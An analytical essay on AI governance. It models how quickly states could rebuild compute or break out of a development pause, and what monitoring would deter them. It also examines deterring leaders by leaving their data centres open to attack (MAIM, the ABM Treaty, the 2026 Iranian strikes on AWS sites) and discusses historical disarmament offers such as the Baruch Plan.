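A state that gives up chips can build or buy new ones. Suppose a leading state keeps 40% of its compute abroad and breaks its promise, so the host destroys those chips. If the remaining 60% keeps doubling every six months, the state will be back at its old level in 6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 4.4 months.

Losing 40% of its compute would also slow a state's AI research by less than 40%. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, so that a state needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast. With 60% of its compute left, the state would do research at √0.6, or about 77%, of its former speed, a slowdown of about 23%.

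Even 4.4 months may be an overestimate, because it assumes that a state with fewer chips also adds fewer new ones. If its suppliers deliver as many chips as they would have without the loss, the state recovers in 2.9 months and could replace its entire stock within six months.

| Share of compute lost | Slowdown in research | Recovery if new chips are proportional to those left | Recovery if deliveries continue as planned |
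|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 4.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 70% | 45% | 10.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 68% | 19.9 months | 5.6 months |

After a large loss, the supply of new chips therefore matters more than the exact number destroyed. A state that regains its old level of compute may still be weaker relative to its rivals, whose compute has been growing too. But if it wants to develop a weapon that takes a fixed amount of computing, regaining that level matters more than matching its rivals.

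Data centres and the chip supply chain take longer to replace than chips. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that developers need about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a country might need a decade or more to recover if states had dismantled both the existing AI chips and the supply chain that produces them. At the other extreme, a state that gives up only its leading developers' chips might simply requisition others, since much of the world's AI compute is not used by those developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

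A doubling time of six months is rather fast for a whole country. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 8.7 months. At that rate, a state that lost 40% of its capacity would take 6.4 months to recover it. Individual developers can expand faster. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the compute used to train leading language models has been doubling every 5.2 months. These rates may fall once the largest developers use so many of the world's chips that they can't grow much faster than chip production.

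### Gan's model of a pause

Chips alone don't restore a lead, because the state also has to use them to develop better AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long that would take and whether a rival could respond in time. In its scenario, two countries, one about six months ahead of the other, agree to stop developing more capable AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, because the agreement limits how they use their chips but not how many they have.

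Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speed depends on how capable a country's AI already is, because better AI helps with further research, and on the square root of the compute used for it. If compute doubles every six months, research capacity therefore doubles every year.

Suppose the follower secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already developed:

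follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × remaining gap

In the example, δ is 10.6%. If the gap is 100 units wide, the follower at first closes it at a rate of about 13 units a month, with 10.6 coming from diffusion and 2.4 from its own research. Once the gap is down to 10 units, diffusion adds only about 1 a month and the follower has to do most of the work itself. If its own research ran at a constant speed a, it would close a gap of G in

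T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Because diffusion fades, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. (Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the values of δ and a to fit them.)

A breakout that begins later in the pause takes less time because the follower has more chips, while its starting capability and the gap it faces stay the same. Catching up takes 12 months if the breakout begins at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it begins after one year, and 5.74 months if it begins after two.

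The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a breakout and the leader can restart at once. If the breakout began on the first day of the pause, the leader would restart two months before the follower caught up. If it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors discovered the breakout.

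### How much monitoring would both sides pay for?

To find out when an agreement can last, Gan gave each outcome a value that is the same for both countries.

| What the two countries do | What they get |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1 each |
| One advances and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |

If the other side discovers a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Otherwise, the country that cheated gets 3.2. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating yields an average of 2.5, which is no better than keeping to the pause.

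Suppose monitoring would uncover a breakout at an average rate of q times a month, and the response window is w months. The chance of discovering the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−qw), which reaches 32% when qw = 0.383. With a 12-month window, q has to be at least 0.032, so inspectors could take up to about 31 months on average to find a breakout, more than twice the length of the window. Halving the window would double the required rate.

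Monitoring at rate q lowers each country's payoff by 27q. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed, q | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
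| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the two countries would both accept and keep an agreement. They might fail to agree even before then, because each still does best to race if it expects the other to. By month 24, they could still deter cheating, but they would have to spend so much on monitoring that both would rather race. The month 18.9 cutoff changes greatly under other assumptions.

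| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative. Gan did not base the national values on evidence, and the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. The assumed lag of six months is at least plausible, since Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. The general direction is much more reliable than the dates, because as long as the follower's compute keeps growing while both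 countries' capabilities stay fixed, its catch-up time must fall and eventually approach zero.

Two of the assumptions matter especially for a state that fears for its survival. The first is that a 32% chance of discovery is enough. That chance makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that figure to 5% with a 12-month window, the two countries would need a q of 0.25, more than four times the most they are willing to pay for. A frightened state might well pay more, though it might also refuse to rely on its rival to conclude that cheating is unprofitable.

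The other assumption is that the victim of a breakout would respond. In the example it does, because it prefers a race with a 40% risk of catastrophe to losing. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the risk from a race is about 80%, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join in. Its threat to restart therefore isn't credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and Gan finds that an agreement would be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

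### When the rivals are nearly equal

In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to reach when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower doesn't have to rely on diffusion, so its progress doesn't slow as it closes the gap. If it is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The two countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter the follower, which costs more than they will pay, so they never reach an agreement. They could reach one if monitoring cost half as much.

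If the two are also equally capable, either moves ahead as soon as it cheats. What matters then is how long a secret lead has to become before it is decisive. Let D be the number of months in which research capacity doubles. If a lead of 12 months is decisive, the response window after d months of the pause is

w = D × log₂[1 + (2^(12/D) − 1) / 2^(d/D)]

With D = 12, the window shrinks from 12 months to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. An agreement is possible until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is ever possible.

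The same formula also applies to a rival's fear of the leader. The 18.9-month result comes from the follower's catch-up time, and Gan assumes that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months whenever it began. But the leader's compute grows too, and if this shortens the 12 months as the formula describes, the leader's breakout becomes the more urgent threat and the last possible date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

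An agreement is also harder to reach if the leader would probably win a race. In the example, each country gets an equal share of control if both race. If the leader's share is 55% instead, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat, and an agreement is possible only until month 10.8. If the share is 60%, an agreement is possible only until month 2.9.

Gan treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself, which may be too strong. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still reach the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. The follower loses the benefit of diffusion once it is ahead, and its own research is much slower. The window matters only if the follower could do serious harm during its temporary lead.

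### Limiting the use of chips and limiting their number

An inspector who tested both countries' AI systems throughout the pause would find no change in the systems or the gap between them. After two years, however, each country would have 16 times as much compute and could do research four times as fast. The agreement limits the use of compute but lets the stock grow, so the longer the pause lasts, the more each country could do if it broke the agreement.

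Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would allow a build-up of compute that would greatly speed up an uncontrolled burst of progress if the deal broke down. The deal would pause software progress from about 2030, while total compute grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. With 10,000 times as much compute, research would run 100 times as fast as it did at the same level of capability in 2030, if the square-root rule still held at that scale. Forethought concedes that the extra compute could also help make AI safer. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would address the risk of such a burst by destroying the compute that the countries built after the deal.

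A freeze on the number of chips would address the cause more directly. Gan found that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Setting that growth to zero in the same equations gives about 15 months, and the figure no longer falls as the pause continues, so monitoring that was sufficient on the first day would still be sufficient five years later. Also destroying half of the follower's chips would raise its catch-up time only to about 18 months, because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion.

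Freezing or destroying declared chips makes hidden ones more important. The same account of Plan A estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, so a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. If a state has hidden the other 1% and the declared stock grows tenfold, the hidden chips fall to about 0.1% of the total. If states instead destroy nine-tenths of the declared stock, the hidden chips make up about 9%. A smaller stock takes longer to rebuild, but inspectors have to be more certain that they have found all the chips.

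### Better algorithms

A frozen stock of chips would still support more capable AI over time as developers improved their training data, model designs and training methods. If reaching a given capability takes a third as much computing as it did a year ago, the same chips can do what would have taken three times as many chips then.

Estimates of this progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Improvement of three times a year has the same effect as doubling the stock of chips every 7.6 months, which is faster than the world's computing capacity is now growing.

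A state that wants to regain a capability may move faster still, because it already knows that the capability is possible. It may also be able to train a new model on the output of an existing strong one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025, using the median across levels of capability, or about 60 using a weighted average. A commenter objected that the method was unreliable, because the results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. The median seems safer, because it didn't change when the analyst left out the two models that the commenter thought were driving the result. It may still be too high for a state under a pause, especially if the state has deleted the strong models whose output it could have trained on.

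A freeze might also slow algorithmic progress. Some improvements help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in one very small experiment and 26 times as efficient in another that used 30 times as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports these experiments, suggests that growth in compute may explain most of the progress that others have attributed to new ideas. If so, developers with a fixed stock of chips would improve their algorithms much more slowly. But Epoch AI notes that AI became more capable in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over the research and each improvement made them better at finding the next.

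The formula for two equal countries gives a rough idea of the stakes. In the figures below, a gain in efficiency counts the same as having more chips.

| What happens during the pause | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | 12.4 |
| Compute doubles every nine months | 17.1 |
| Compute is frozen and algorithms improve threefold a year | 14.8 |
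| Compute is frozen and algorithms improve tenfold a year | 8.7 |
| Compute and algorithms are both frozen | No limit from this cause |

A freeze on chips alone therefore achieves little if algorithms keep improving at these rates. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. Their proposed agreement would ban keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored data centres. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 such chips today. If the number needed fell each year to a third of the previous year's, 16 chips would be enough after about eight years, or in less than four if it fell to a tenth.

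Progress may also come in jumps that give inspectors no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They think a ban on research is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Enforcing such a ban looks harder than counting chips, because a researcher can keep an idea secret more easily than a government can hide a data centre. It would be harder still if AI systems did most of the research.

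### How this compares with the decay of penalties

A penalty stops deterring a leader that has outgrown the countries that would impose it, while a removed capability returns once the state has had time to rebuild it. Either can happen without the other. In Gan's pause, both countries' compute grows at the same rate, so an embargo might hurt the leader as much after two years as at the start, but by then the leader has less than half as much time to respond to a breakout by its rival. Conversely, a leader might outgrow its trading partners within five years and no longer fear an embargo, but still need another five to rebuild a chip industry it had dismantled.

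The time a state needs to rebuild a capability depends partly on its power. A richer state can build factories faster, and one with better AI can design chips and algorithms faster. Such a state may also feel strong enough to expel the inspectors who would notice the rebuilding. If a state gains power after giving up a capability, rebuilding that was expected to take ten years might take only three.

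States can allow for this by reviewing the agreement regularly and tightening it as the response window shrinks, for example with faster inspections or a lower limit on chips. The leader has to consent to each change. If the agreement removes capability and has worked so far, the leader's rivals can still respond to a refusal by restarting their own programmes or attacking, so the leader has much the same reason to agree as it had at the beginning. If the agreement relies on a penalty instead, the leader has been free to grow stronger, and may no longer need its rivals' trust by the time they ask for a larger penalty.

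## Can a state show restraint by leaving its data centres open to attack?

Rivals can deter a leading state from breaking its word only while they can still hurt it. The leader could reassure them through retained vulnerability, which means deliberately leaving some of its own assets, such as the data centres that run its AI, open to attack so that rivals can retaliate. The leader gives up defences but keeps its weapons and compute.

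A leading state that leaves its data centres open to attack both gives up a capability and changes its own incentives. It can no longer protect the data centres, so the fear of losing them holds it back from dominating its rival. Suppose it would gain 10 by dominating its rival and lose 20 if the rival destroyed its data centres in return. It does best to hold back if retaliation has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. A secret defence that cut the chance to 40% would reduce the expected loss to 8, and the state would then do better to dominate its rival.

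As a penalty for breaking a commitment, an attack on a state's data centres has two advantages over lost trade or angry voters. A rival can carry it out without anyone's help, and the penalty may grow as the state gets richer from AI, because the state would then have more to lose if its data centres were attacked. But that wealth may also give the state better defences.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

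The United States and the Soviet Union made a commitment of this kind in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in May 1972. According to *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, an official summary on the Federation of American Scientists' website, each country could defend only two areas, one around its capital and one around a base for long-range missiles. Each area could have at most 100 interceptor missiles. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence.

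The treaty was meant to ensure that neither side could strike first and survive the reply. Even fifteen surviving warheads could devastate the attacker's cities, but a hundred good interceptors covering its whole territory might stop all fifteen. The same hundred around a single missile base would leave the cities exposed. The historian James Cameron writes that the treaty fitted Schelling's view of arms control, in which the basic aim is a stable balance between the superpowers.

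The negotiators also tried to stop either side from preparing to break out of the treaty. They banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and systems for reloading launchers quickly. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so they could not help defend the interior. Large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so each side could expect early notice of a breach. The two countries agreed only to discuss limits on defences based on new physical principles.

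Neither side gave up as much as these rules might suggest. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* recounts that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had wanted a limited defence against accidental or small attacks, including from China, but had to accept a much smaller system. It adds that the Soviet government had concluded that a race to build missile defences was not in its interest. Congress refused to pay for a site around Washington, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the allowance to one site each. A state gives up little by promising to stay vulnerable when protection would be expensive and unreliable anyway, so the promise reveals little about what the state would do if protection became easy.

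American critics never accepted the bargain. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, describes opponents of arms control in the Reagan years who thought that Nixon and Kissinger had given up a national defence while letting the Soviets cheat. (The official summary, however, reports that whenever the United States questioned a Soviet activity, the activity stopped or further information settled the matter.) In *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, asked why President Clinton wanted to defend troops and allies overseas but leave Americans at home vulnerable to nuclear attack.

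In his *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), President George W. Bush argued that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic note to Russia, which gave the required six months' notice and cited other countries' missile programmes. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, construction began within days on a site in Alaska that the treaty would have banned.

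President Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences (*Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, 2001). Missile defence technology was still poor, so the United States remained vulnerable to Russian attack even after it left the treaty. But a state leading in AI might withdraw from a similar agreement on data centres just when its new defences had begun to work.

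### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* partly on the ABM Treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, or seemed likely to lose control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

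The threatened attacks escalate in stages. Rivals begin with espionage, then secretly spoil training runs, steal model weights or make chips fail more often. They then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The last stage is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a larger war. They would put large data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with their missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger residents. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections and, without revealing a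 site's secrets, report whether it was following the rules. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM a rival acts before the leader has a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A rival can therefore threaten to destroy exposed data centres as a punishment, which works only if the leader minds losing them enough, or destroy them early to stop the leader from finishing its project.

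### Exposure by accident and exposure by agreement

Today's data centres are exposed for reasons unrelated to reassurance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest ones produce too much heat to go underground easily, and that most AI developers have lax security. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a defender of MAIM distinguishes this existing vulnerability from a policy of preserving it as technology changes. For example, if developers learned to train models across many small sites, states that valued the balance might still agree to keep their chips in a few large ones.

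The difference matters to a rival that is deciding when to strike. Suppose a war would cost the rival 1 and domination would cost it 5, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader will try to dominate it. A strike now has an 80% chance of stopping the leader, so the rival's expected loss from striking is

1 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.4

It could instead wait a year and strike only if the leader makes a bid for dominance. If the data centres are still as exposed as they are now, the expected loss from waiting is

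0.4 × (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 0.8

so the rival waits. But if it expects new defences to cut its chance of success to 30%, waiting brings an expected loss of

0.4 × (1 + 0.7 × 5) = 1.8

and it does better to strike at once.

With these numbers, the rival will wait if a strike next year would have more than a 50% chance of success. A rival may therefore attack exposed data centres if it expects the exposure to end, and a believable promise to keep them exposed gives it a reason to wait. The example assumes that the rival would recognise a bid for dominance in time.

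### Would rivals notice a bid for dominance and dare to stop it?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would know when to attack or that sabotage would work. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows what they mean, but AI progress is gradual, so a rival has to decide which small step justifies an attack. Even if it can see the data centre, it may be unable to judge how dangerous a model is. Sabotage may also fail, and because the leading state could replace lost chips within a year or two, a rival might have to keep attacking.

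Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is at least one usable red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a power grid failure is obvious, whereas AI may take over research from humans gradually.

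Hendrycks and Khoja also consider David Abecassis's argument that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that it would take months to years in most forecasts, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster. An earlier line would give rivals more time, but it would also forbid more ordinary research and make a mistaken attack more likely.

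The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If sabotaging an American AI project could lead to nuclear war, China might prefer to risk American domination. The nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a successful deterrent could therefore also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

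A state that leads in AI can protect even unfortified data centres by threatening massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. The commenter who defends MAIM calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. To make its data centres truly vulnerable, a state would also have to promise a limited response to an attack on its own territory, and few rivals would believe such a promise.

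Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, ask why a state would give in to the threat of sabotage, since it would lose its programme by stopping and lose much the same if it were attacked. Suppose success would be worth 10 to the state. If sabotage would destroy only the project, the state should carry on even if the chance of sabotage is 95%, because it still expects to gain 0.5. If it would lose another 5 in an attack, it should carry on only if the chance of sabotage is below two thirds. To deter the state, an attack must therefore threaten more than the forbidden project. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only serve consumers, which makes an attack both less likely to escalate and less of a deterrent.

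Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and fortifying its data centres would reveal its hostile intentions. This is a good argument as long as fortification has no innocent explanation, but since the war in the Gulf it has had one.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

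On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Amazon divides its Emirati data centres into three zones, two of which went offline.

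The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the sites had guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders but nothing to stop a missile. The outages were mostly local because Amazon designs its services so that other data centres can take over when one fails. Losing several in the same zone is more serious, since the rest may not have enough capacity.

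Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Six months later, Amazon's Bahrain operation was still effectively offline, and the company had given up trying to recover the data stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

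A much weaker state had thus disabled major data centres for at least half a year with cheap weapons, which supports the claim that such buildings are easy targets. But most customers moved easily, which suggests that a rival would have to hit many sites at once to set back a large AI programme. The exposed data centres also did not deter the United States from attacking Iran. This is weak evidence against retained vulnerability, because the data centres were worth little compared with what was at stake in the war, and nobody had offered them as a guarantee.

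Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran went on to name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets. It reports that Iran then threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi, but did not carry out that threat. Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres. Emirati officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They are also considering underground sites, facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, interceptors and electronic jamming. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

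Other sources predict or recommend more protection. In il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l’idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026), an analyst predicts that the Gulf's next building boom will be underground. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends much stronger protection for data centres, though against the theft of AI models by other states. Eight days after the first strikes, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) called for governments to disperse data centres and treat them as critical infrastructure.

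Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after Iran's attacks started. Nobody had promised to leave the data centres exposed, and once Iran had exploited the weakness, the owners and their hosts began to remove it. A leader preparing for a breakout would take the same measures and could cite Iranian drones as the reason, so a rival could not easily tell whether a breakout was planned. Stronger air defences would also protect any chips that a leader had placed in the Gulf as security for its good behaviour.

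### Keeping out thieves and third states

Bush's complaint about the ABM Treaty applies here too, because a country that leaves itself open to its main rival may also leave itself open to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues face this problem. They observe that a spy can get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack, and they rely on such access to make sabotage possible. Yet they also want companies to guard their model weights so that terrorists can't steal them.

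RAND's design for a strongly protected data centre divides the site into strictly separated parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND believes that states could build such sites with existing technology, though their limited connections and fixed software would make them unsuitable for many uses. If the leader's most important data centres met this standard, a rival could no longer rely on espionage and quiet sabotage, the least dangerous steps of the MAIM ladder, and might have only missiles left.

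A state could compromise by protecting the model while leaving the building exposed. RAND's design is meant to stop an attacker from stealing or altering a model, not to keep the site running during a war. A large data centre also needs a great deal of electricity, and a rival could cut the power even if it could not read any files. Help Net Security reports an estimate of 751 megawatts for Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic.

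This would keep out thieves but not third states with drones or missiles. Distance would help, since a site in Indiana is far out of range of the drones Iran used in the Gulf. But the few countries that could hit it with long-range missiles are nuclear powers, and the United States might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one.

States could also allow small defences and ban large ones, as the ABM Treaty did. A data centre with twenty interceptors might stop an attack by fifteen drones but not one by two hundred. The rival would worry about how quickly the leader could add more interceptors. It would also have to consider that the leader might launch a surprise attack on its forces, because twenty interceptors might be enough to stop the few missiles it had left.

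Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a more selective option, a joint off-switch that would let several states disable an AI project. The leader could then defend its buildings against everyone and still be vulnerable to the states that shared the switch. But hackers from other countries would try to take control of the switch, and the leader's own engineers might find a way to disconnect it.

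### Could the leader protect itself quietly?

A rival that relies on the leader staying vulnerable needs to know how quickly that could change and whether anyone would see it happening. The times in the table are rough guesses, except the estimate for underground construction, which comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| How the leader could end its vulnerability | Time needed | Would a rival notice? |
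|---|---|---|
| Threaten massive retaliation | None | Yes, since the threat works only if the rival hears it |
| Copy models and data to other sites | Hours or days | Probably not |
| Improve computer security | Weeks to years | Perhaps only when its own cyberattack fails |
| Install air defences | Months | Usually, but they may look like protection against third states |
| Spread compute over many sites | Years, or less if existing sites can work together | Yes, but it may look like normal business |
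| Build underground | Three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre | Probably, during construction |

A ban on underground data centres would be the easiest to enforce. If an ordinary one-gigawatt site takes two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. They add that rivals could sabotage it during construction and that it would be very hard to expand. But a government that can't afford to bury its data centres gives up little by promising not to.

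The faster methods threaten the agreement more. Copies of a model would not replace lost chips, but they would save the leader from training the model again. Better computer security is almost impossible to ban, because the leader needs it against criminals, and a rival can't easily tell how good it is without attempting an attack. A rival that relied mainly on cyberattacks might therefore overestimate its own power for years.

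Advanced AI could make this worse. A leader with much better AI could find and repair the flaws in its own software before a rival used them, or learn to train models across sites too small to attract attention. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that superintelligence might produce a missile defence that leaves an adversary unable to strike back. If Fearon is right that no such defence will be reliable, the leader will remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation whatever it promises, so its rivals have less to fear. If he is wrong, the leader could stop being vulnerable just as it becomes able to dominate them.

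MAIM avoids part of this difficulty because rivals would act before the leader had superintelligence. The leader's data centres would have to stay exposed only until a bid for dominance became visible. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore present MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would give states some years to build a system of verification. But AI far short of superintelligence might strengthen the leader's defences. If the leader could install new kinds of defence within weeks, the ABM Treaty's approach of discussing them as they appeared would be too slow.

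The states sharing a joint off-switch could test it, which is an advantage over exposure to missiles. They might shut down a site for an hour every month, whereas nobody can rehearse a missile strike on a rival's data centre. But each test would show only that the switch worked that day, and a leading state that had found a way round it could let every test succeed until it was ready to act.

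## What happened when states gave up weapons or offered to?

The United States gave up little when it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because missile defences barely worked at the time. Other states have scrapped warships, destroyed missiles and shipped nuclear material abroad. A few did so when they were stronger than their rivals. More often they were bargaining with an equal or yielding to a stronger power, and some got little more than a promise in return.

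### Leading states that offered restraint

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch expected this to make cheating easy to recognise, because a government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it used the plant for. Punishment would be automatic, and no state could veto it.

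The two sides disagreed about who should go first. Baruch proposed in his speech that the work proceed in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*). According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, according to a telegram from Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The Soviet government wanted the ban before any serious negotiation about controls because it thought the United States could otherwise use its monopoly to force its plan on everyone else (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*).

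At the end of December the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). By early 1947 the plan had failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

When a state agrees to give up weapons later, other states have only its promise until it does. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its chance of building a bomb while the United States still had some, and would then have had to trust the Americans to give up their bombs. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States instead. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and the Americans would have destroyed theirs before anyone could check for such work.

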